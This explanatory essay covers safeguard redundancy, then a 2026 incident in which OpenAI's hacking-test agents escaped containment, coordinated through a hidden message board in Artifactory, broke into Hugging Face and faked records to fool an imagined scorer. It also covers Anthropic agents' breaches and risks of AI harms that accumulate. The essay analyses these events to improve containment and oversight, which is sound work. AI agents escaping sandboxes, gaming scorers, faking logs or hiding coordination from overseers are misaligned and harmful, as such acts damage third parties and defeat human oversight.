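Sagan had argued that backup devices in the nuclear weapons system can do more harm than good, and later made a similar case about people. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards to nuclear plants, as the United States was doing after the attacks of September 2001, could make the plants less secure. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists, or make a mistake that disables the others. Guards may also relax because they expect someone else to respond, which Sagan called "social shirking", and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

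All three have counterparts in AI. Redundant parts need something to coordinate them, which adds complexity. Downer points out that engineers can't keep adding backups for the coordinator, because each backup would need a coordinator of its own. An AI company with several monitors needs a system to decide which alarms a person should review, and in OpenAI's tests that system sometimes ranked serious sabotage too low to page the security team. The people who maintain a filter, though not the filter itself, might slack off if they think the monitor will catch whatever the filter misses.

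Riskier use is perhaps the most likely of the three. If a new safeguard cuts the rate of misses by a factor of ten, and the company then runs ten times as many dangerous tasks, the expected number of misses is unchanged. That may be sensible, since companies often add safeguards so that they can do more, but the company should not also count the safeguard as a reduction in risk.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody had. Bunn showed this by changing one assumption. In Sagan's example a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing each guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. The chance that at least one guard stops the attack is then:

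| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless, which is hard to believe given how many places employ more. Bunn thought extra guards might even make each one more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outnumbered, but a larger force might stay and fight. With more guards, a plant can also require two people for any critical task, which protects against a traitor.

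Later work did not settle the argument. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal as Sagan's had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Sagan and Bunn were closer than the title of Sagan's article suggests, since Sagan did not claim that adding guards always backfires and Bunn accepted that it sometimes could.

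### Designing and measuring independence

Combining safeguards is still worthwhile when their failures are partly correlated. In the example with a shared cause, one safeguard misses 5% of harmful events and three together miss 0.5%, a tenfold improvement. The danger is in assuming that the three fail independently, which would give a miss rate of 0.0125%, and then giving an agent access that only such a low rate would justify.

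Companies can also make their safeguards more independent. For hardware, Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, shielding parts from each other, and not sharing power, controls or location. An AI company could pair a model that reads an agent's reasoning with a fixed network rule that works whatever the agent writes, and protect them with separate passwords. Buying a second monitor from another developer probably helps less, since even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. The Astra results suggest that using different kinds of evidence is more useful, because chain-of-thought monitoring got worse while action monitoring got better. OpenAI attributed part of that improvement, however, to flaws in the tests and to clumsier concealment by Astra.

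To measure independence, the company has to run the same harmful events past every layer, including events that an earlier layer would normally have blocked, and record which layers miss which events. For the three safeguards in the example, a thousand test events are enough to detect a β of 10%, because they would produce about five joint misses if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, and most likely none if the layers are independent. Confirming that the joint miss rate is no higher than 0.0125%, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 24,000 events without a single joint miss.

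The events should include deliberate attempts by people or models to get past the safeguards, because random samples will miss gaps that a search would find. Bunn recommended similar tests for nuclear plants, which already held mock attacks with harmless weapons, and wanted teams independent of the guards to design the exercises. One weakness he noted is that the guards always know when a test is happening.

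## What combined in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI agent can hack. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve secret data called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test.

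Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published in August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" below refer to that written reasoning, which may not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

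### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a service that keeps copies of packages from the internet. An agent could install what it needed without going online itself. The agents shared one instance of Artifactory, and many used the same password for it.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but the attempt left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, guessed that some other agent might have it and left a note in Artifactory requesting it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board. They could do this without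 hacking because the shared password let them write files.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped in part by information from the board. In late June agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, stopped giving new runs the shared password, and blocked the flaws it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

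Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again by another route. On 8 July they started a new message board in Artifactory by writing messages as folder names. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day it found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents joined in. OpenAI says they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

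OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July many of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all the main coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about something else they had done.

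### Three warnings

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
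| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later |

Responders worked out on 27 June that agents were communicating, but in early July the incident-response leaders still did not appreciate this. The warning from the Davis-Besse plant was lost in much the same way before the Three Mile Island accident.

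The headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) goes a little further than OpenAI's report, in which the company concedes that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier response would not necessarily have been the right one. OpenAI responded quite forcefully on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a set of software flaws. It fixed those flaws and then gave thousands of agents the same kind of tasks and another shared copy of the same service.

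### A check that did not exist

The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But the task instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any method other than the specified flaw, and the agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym. They concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

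Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting to learn about the scorer or get into it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so many had both aims. Hugging Face's investigators, who saw the attack from the target's side, believe the agents were looking for answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who had the advantage of seeing the agents' reasoning, consider the scorer the main aim.

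If they are right, a rule against cheating made the cheating much more elaborate. Agents that expected no check could have submitted the calculated flag and stopped. OpenAI would have had a false test result, but the agents would have had less reason to attack anyone. Sagan warned that extra safeguards can backfire, and here the agents' expectation of a safeguard seems to have had that effect.

The scoring also gave the agents little reason not to cheat. The computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors examined it and found that an agent caught cheating would get the same failing mark as one that admitted it could not solve the task. An agent with an impossible task therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox considers this scoring a probable reason for the agents' behaviour, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article.

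### Which conditions were necessary?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its report also describes several other conditions. Nobody has varied all of them together in an experiment, so the roles in this table are judgements based mostly on observational evidence.

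| Condition | Main evidence | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service connected to the internet | It carried the agents' messages and gave them a way out | Necessary |
| A shared password | OpenAI withdrew it before the July attack | Helped in May and June, but not necessary in July |
| Impossible tasks | Unsolved tasks dominated the message board | Sent agents looking for another way |
| Long work budgets | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board | Amplified the effect of impossible tasks |
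| Training that rewarded cheating | Agents probed their surroundings more as training went on | Probably amplified the others |
| Communication between agents | Most agents on the board joined the attack soon after one discovery | Amplified the damage |
| Reduced safeguards | Break-ins fell more than 100-fold with OpenAI's normal product settings | Amplified the others, and may have been necessary |
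| Missed warnings | The tests continued after 27 June | Left the other conditions in place |

The repair of 5 and 6 July is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. OpenAI took away the shared password, blocked the known flaws and erased the board, and the agents still got out. The password, those flaws and the erased board had helped agents in May and June, but none of them can have been necessary for the July attack. Removing Artifactory from the agents' environment altogether would almost certainly have prevented this attack, because it was their main route to the internet and their meeting place, but OpenAI did not try that until after 20 July.

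The attack on Hugging Face also required the exposed passwords and the flaws in the company's own systems. An attack on someone else might still have been possible without them, since the agents also broke into a program that another company's customer was running on a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Impossible tasks and long budgets

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If every task had a similar number of agents working on it, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the incident mathematically, also treats infeasible tasks as the reason agents came to the board.

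The number of tasks never solved can differ from the number that are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, cannot be solved with the specified flaw. That estimate and the count of never-solved tasks can both be right if models solved some of the extra tasks in other ways, since OpenAI's scorer did not check the method.

Longer runs may also explain part of that ratio. An agent with a solvable task can finish and stop, but one with an impossible task may keep working until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its test environment and eventually take part in the board. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to see the most they could do. So impossible tasks may have led agents to the board partly by making their runs longer, which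 would be a cascade as well as an amplification. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare agents that spent the same time on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

### What the model had learned

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also accidentally rewarded some cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. When OpenAI later reviewed part of the model's training, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but their content became more serious.

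The model was also in training while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. Erasing the board in July could not remove whatever the model had learned from using it. If this is what happened, a security flaw in May changed the model, which then found the next flaw in July. A security team looking only at the rebuilt service would have missed this, as would a training team looking only at the model's scores.

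The evidence for this is only suggestive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. Whether the research model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to join the attack also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. If the research model ran 95% of all the agents in the test, it was no more likely to join. OpenAI withheld some of the numbers from these experiments as trade secrets.

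### What communication added

Once an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's private files, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Without the board, each agent would have had to find the passwords and the flaw itself.

The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and some assigned work to others. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. For example, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report how the scorer worked only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, however long it ran. They also admit it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how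 much was a distraction. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the inquiry's cut-off date.

Communication also sometimes held agents back. One agent found that it could send email from a hacked account and asked on the message board whether it should write to a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The benefit was limited, because both agents still had access to the board, which was full of stolen passwords.

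*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), published in November, comes closer to a controlled experiment. It recreated parts of the incident with new agents. In one version, a line in the agents' configuration listed a shared message board. In the control version, the same line listed a read-only store of packages, although the board was still running. Listing the board was enough to start agents coordinating on it, and the difference between the two groups was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003). This supports the first step of the July incident, that agents will use a board they can easily find. The experiment did not reproduce the password sharing that made the board dangerous, because none of the 233 agents that held a password or similar key opened the board. The comparison also changed only one condition, so it cannot measure an interaction between two.

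### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. After the incident, it tested how often agents broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and harness that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to do so fell by a factor of more than 100. (OpenAI's report calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place and that of Codex, its coding tool, in another.) The instructions and the harness changed together, so the figure can't show which mattered more.

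OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold improvement could have left some attackers. If there were 20,000 agents and 700 joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. Seven agents could hardly have organised projects on the scale that 700 did, so the damage might have fallen even further than the number of attackers. But it took only one agent to start the main board and one to find the passwords.

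OpenAI adds that the classifiers in its products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This is only somewhat reassuring, because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks and the classifiers would presumably flag an honest attempt too. A company can't measure a model's full hacking ability with those classifiers on, but it can run the test in an environment with no shared service, or remove tasks that no model has ever solved.

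### Conditions that only coincided

Agents worked hard to fake the record of their own actions, which was some of the most alarming behaviour in the incident but probably contributed nothing to the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found at least some faked results in about 7% of the records they examined. (*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) misreports this figure as the success rate of agents that tried.) The faked entries they found were small tests aimed at the imaginary scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the records it gave to Wijk and colleagues.

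The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems also played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. But these attacks set off the alert of 19 July, so without them OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the break-in.

### Did the risks compound?

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* divides the incident into five stages: an agent takes a shortcut to a better score, gets out of its test environment, obtains usable access to something outside, continues for long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has done harm. If every stage is necessary, the chance of harm is the product of the chances of each stage given the ones before it, as with the burglar who must get through a gate and then a door. Halving any one of these chances would halve the risk. This division fits the July events well, but it is an assumption of the paper's simulation, not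 a finding.

To show compounding in the epidemiologists' sense, researchers would have to run, for instance, both solvable and impossible tasks with and without a message board. OpenAI has published no experiment like this. The spread of the attack through the message board is good evidence that communication increased the harm from one agent's discovery, but the size of that increase, compared with the sum of the separate effects, is unknown.

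OpenAI's word "rare" is easier to dispute. All three parts of its "confluence" were present on 12 and 13 May, when agents that could not get a file kept looking for it and began leaving one another notes, and again in late June. The combination may occur in only a small share of runs, since the 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI started, but a company that starts tens of thousands of runs should expect to see it regularly. It was also not wholly "unexpected" by July, because the responders of 27 June had described most of it.

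### A failure of containment, alignment or management?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. The case for that view is strong. OpenAI relied on Artifactory to let agents work without going online, but the agents used it to go online, communicate and pass each other tools. They got past both the barrier around them and the barriers between them through this one service, which makes it a common cause of two failures. Without it, agents with the same habits would probably have stayed contained. The case for blaming one bug is much weaker, because the agents kept finding new ones, including several that Artifactory's developer had not known about.

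OpenAI later put more weight on alignment, and blamed models for "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched all their records for agents that considered telling a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. A few agents refused to take part, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". A well-aligned agent would have refused even with every barrier open. However, OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and harness, so a company needs to address the setting as well as the model.

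California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports. The three warnings support his argument, as does the gradual acceptance of agents' odd use of Artifactory, which resembles the drift that Vaughan found at NASA. But no court has tested his claims yet, and warnings are always easier to recognize after an accident. The decision of 27 June would look more reasonable if the same staff had dealt with hundreds of harmless alerts that month, but neither report gives the number of alerts.

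These explanations are compatible. If the attack needed a way out, agents willing to use it and a company that let the test continue, each critic can be right that fixing one of these factors would have prevented it. But the explanations imply different outcomes when only some of the factors are fixed. By September OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, an agent still got out of its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. If that account is accurate, the new monitoring worked, but the new barriers failed and the response was still too slow.

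The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had publicly reported 27 cases. The higher figure would help in judging how rare the July conditions were, but only if OpenAI also disclosed which conditions each case involved.

### What the outside inquiry could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later. Their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI responded. They therefore report in detail what the agents did, but include almost nothing on whether the company should have stopped them.

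OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld some figures and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

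The choice of records is a less obvious limit. OpenAI selected most of the roughly 1,300 records by searching for agents that had used the main message board. Nobody outside OpenAI has compared them with the far larger number of agents that never used it. Perrow's complaint about investigators who ignore the plants without accidents applies here. Without records of the other agents, no one can tell how many of them had impossible tasks and large budgets and gave up.

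The records were also too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse them. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models like themselves, which is another reason to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries carefully, especially on motives. The dates and message counts are probably more reliable.

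### Tests at other organisations

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models got out of tests. The company disclosed at the end of July that they had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a case involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The setup instructions for a task mentioned a software package that did not exist. The agent created a malicious package and published it on PyPI, a public site where programmers download software. The package ran on 15 real computer systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner had installed the package, and the agent used passwords from that system to get further into the company's systems.

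This case involved some of the same factors, since the instructions were faulty and the agent had a route to the outside world. But it happened without a message board or a large group of agents. If Anthropic's tests shared a configuration mistake that left them connected to the internet, that mistake may explain most of what happened, and there is less need to look for conditions that amplified each other. In that case, an investigator who counted the three break-ins as three separate confirmations of compounding risk would make the product-rule mistake in reverse, by treating results with a shared cause as independent.

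Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents as well. They also refer to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, about unsanctioned behaviour during its own hacking tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) draws lessons from incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. Such comparisons help identify conditions that recur. But hacking tests often relax safeguards deliberately, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

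### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that its controls must be independent of one another. It now requires high-risk code to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around each agent's environment and one around the larger group of computers, so that the second still works if the first fails. It is also removing or isolating shared services such as Artifactory. OpenAI warns in its report that gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and that agents can combine weaknesses that look minor individually. It plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly to look for such gaps.

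OpenAI did not conclude that persistence or communication is bad in itself. Customers want agents that keep working on hard problems, and OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool. The July agents used the same skills through an unsupervised channel, so OpenAI plans to train models to be more careful with messages from unverified sources. It is unclear whether OpenAI can keep the useful persistence and remove the harmful kind, because the difference often depends on whether the task is possible, which the agent may not know at the start.

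The change most relevant to 27 June is that OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to all work in which a model can use tools. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the July agents wrote about their plans quite openly. The same monitoring would be less reassuring for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which often writes down much less of its reasoning.

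## Could separate AI harms combine into a catastrophe?

The July 2026 incident involved one company's agents and one main target. Some researchers think something similar could happen to whole societies, with AI-assisted fraud, propaganda, unemployment and attacks on infrastructure each making the others harder to deal with. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance under a dictatorship that never ends. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so the case for this risk relies much more on argument than the case about agents does.

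### Sudden and gradual routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is an imaginary superintelligent machine that takes over the world to get materials for making paperclips. In the accumulative kind, many smaller AI harms gradually weaken institutions, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

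Kasirzadeh compares the second kind to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. The comparison captures only part of her theory, because emissions can do great harm just by adding up, while she also expects AI harms to amplify one another. That amplification would be an interaction on the additive scale.

Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash during the blackouts, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

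The scenario shows how the harms might connect, but it is an odd example of gradual collapse. Kasirzadeh's theory is that a modest shock could cause collapse once society is fragile, yet the attack in her scenario would be a disaster in any society. A reader can't tell how much of the damage comes from the earlier decay rather than the attack.

### Existential risk factors

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a defender of the decisive view because Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. But Ord also leaves room for gradual causes. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he separates existential risks from existential risk factors. An asteroid is a direct risk because its impact could end humanity. A war between great powers might not end humanity, but it would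 make other catastrophes more likely by encouraging new weapons and ending cooperation.

Ord measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six and guesses that eliminating great-power war would remove a tenth of it. That reduction, about 1.7 percentage points, is far more than the risk he attributes to asteroids.

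The shares of a risk attributable to different factors can add up to more than the total risk. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a new weapon, removing either one prevents it, so the whole risk is attributable to each. Likewise, removing either smoking or asbestos would have prevented the lung cancer deaths that required both.

Ord is sceptical of stories in which two disasters strike together. If two independent events each have a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. One event might make the other more likely, but this adds little if the second risk was tiny. He imagines a 1-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that multiplies another risk by ten. If the other risk were a natural pandemic ending humanity this century, which he estimates at 1 in 10,000, this would add only 0.0045 percentage points. If everyday political strain instead raised a risk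 from 10% to 11%, the increase would be over 200 times as large. On this reasoning, the AI harms to worry about are the ones that put mild, widespread strain on a society's ability to handle its largest risks.

Ord admits that these probabilities are guesses. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four members of a training programme, praises the idea of risk factors but objects that the book's numbers rest on intuition and expert opinion, with hardly any data to check them against. Ord calls the idea of risk factors "dangerous" in one respect, because almost any good cause lowers existential risk a little, and people could use that to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

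### The polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales sets out the argument as three premises: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined damage will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales claims only that each premise is plausible enough to deserve study.

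He also starts from fairly mild assumptions. No single actor dominates at the outset, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds a machine that pursues its goal without limit, like the paperclip maker. He asks whether things could still go badly wrong in such a world.

The first premise is the easiest to support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. In February 2025, he judged the hacking skills of language models to be rudimentary, a judgment that no longer holds after July 2026. Other harms on his list remain less certain. He notes that disinformation campaigns had probably changed few election results by the time he wrote, and that unemployment might be temporary.

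For the second premise, Bales looks for harms that reduce society's ability to deal with problems in general, since these would make every other harm worse. He does this instead of going through the harms in pairs.

| What AI might do | Why other harms would then get worse |
|---|---|
| Increase unemployment and inequality | Unrest and power struggles weaken the state |
| Cause many emergencies | Institutions run out of money, staff and attention |
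| Make the rich richer | Powerful people can buy protection and have less reason to act |
| Spread disinformation | People can't agree on what the problem is |

The second row is the easiest to express in numbers. Suppose a hospital has 100 spare beds. A cyberattack on a neighbouring hospital sends it 70 patients, and an outbreak sends it another 70. The hospital has a bed for everyone if only one of these happens, but if both happen in the same week, 40 people go without. Such limits are real, as Bales mentions that Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. If the two emergencies came a month apart, however, the hospital might treat everyone.

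The third premise is the most speculative. Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. A small group might gain extreme power and keep it. Governments and companies might hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could steer the result, even if the systems worked as designed. The systems might, for example, pursue economic growth at the expense of human welfare. Finally, AI systems might seize power deliberately.

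Some of these routes conflict, because several of the mechanisms in the table weaken states, while a permanent dictatorship needs a very strong state. Bales answers that some states could weaken as others grew stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup that then built a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the scenario and so makes it less likely.

### A loop through the AI companies

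The harms would be especially worrying if they formed a loop, with each round making the next one worse. One such loop could form among AI companies. AI does more of the research, so models improve faster. Competitors hurry to keep up and spend less time on testing, and oversight of the models falls behind. With fewer human checks to slow the work down, companies hand more of the research to AI.

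Whether such a loop grows or fades depends on how much of a change survives each trip around it. If a fraction g survives, the total effect of an initial change of 1 is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), as long as g is less than 1

When g is 0.5, the loop doubles the original change, and when g is 0.9, it multiplies it by ten. When g is 1 or more, the effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. For a loop with four links, g is the product of the four links' strengths. If each link passes on 80% of the change, g is about 0.41 and the loop multiplies the original change by only 1.7. A real loop can therefore fade quickly, and one weak link is enough to cause this.

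**More automated research produces better models.** Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that AI leads or collaborates closely with people on more than 90% of the work.

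The rise is very fast, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly show how much faster research gets. Suppose the index measured hours, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before. Projects would then take 74% of the old time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead and can run experiments nobody would have had time for. It could be smaller if people spend hours checking the results.

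The index is also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the industry has no standard way to make such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. The company says AI has not reached recursive self-improvement, the point at which it could build better successors on its own. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, citing The Washington Post, says the company sees the sharp increase as a possible sign of progress towards that point.

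The link from faster rivals to less testing has the least evidence. Bales argues that groups that delegate to AI will beat groups that refuse to, and a similar argument applies to a company that tests for longer than its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordinated slowdowns, which suggests he thinks a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. OpenAI appears to have rushed to restart its hacking tests in early July, but that doesn't show that a competitor was the reason.

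Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators review how it develops its models, which would make it harder to cut testing without anyone noticing. However, its three proposed measures of the pace of development cover automated research, the monitoring of agents and the use of computing power, but not how long a company tests a model before releasing it.

**Oversight falls behind.** In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for another automated check, and people look at about 50 of those. Since the system flags one or two records in every thousand, people see between one in a million and one in two million of all the records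 it reads.

That share is tiny, but it may be enough if the automatic monitors work well. But as with OpenAI's flags for GPT-6 Astra, a low number of blocked actions may only mean that the monitor misses actions it should block. The figures also cover only one month, so they can't show whether oversight is catching up or falling behind.

Automation may help oversight. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on all AI research, but about 12% of the computing power spent on research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people.

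If every AI-led task needs a human supervisor, the number of supervisors limits how much a company can automate. Relaxing that requirement removes the limit and allows more automation. But poor oversight can also slow automation. Under OpenAI's new rule, for example, staff must pause work after a serious alert that they can't quickly dismiss. Anthropic's figures don't show that weaker supervision caused the rise in Claude-led work since February, because Anthropic defines such work as still supervised by a person.

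The loop is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured g. The loop also matters for Bales's model, which assumes that people can keep up with the pace of change. If automated research made that assumption false, his fairly mild starting point would no longer apply.

### Can anyone test these claims?

Critics often say that gradual catastrophes are too vague to test, since almost any bad news could count as another step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is complex and that simple stories such as the paperclip machine ignore this. She proposes monitoring different parts of society for early warnings and simulating how the harms interact. But most of the complaint still holds for now, because by her own account researchers don't yet know which warnings to look for, and she doesn't set the thresholds at which harm becomes critical.

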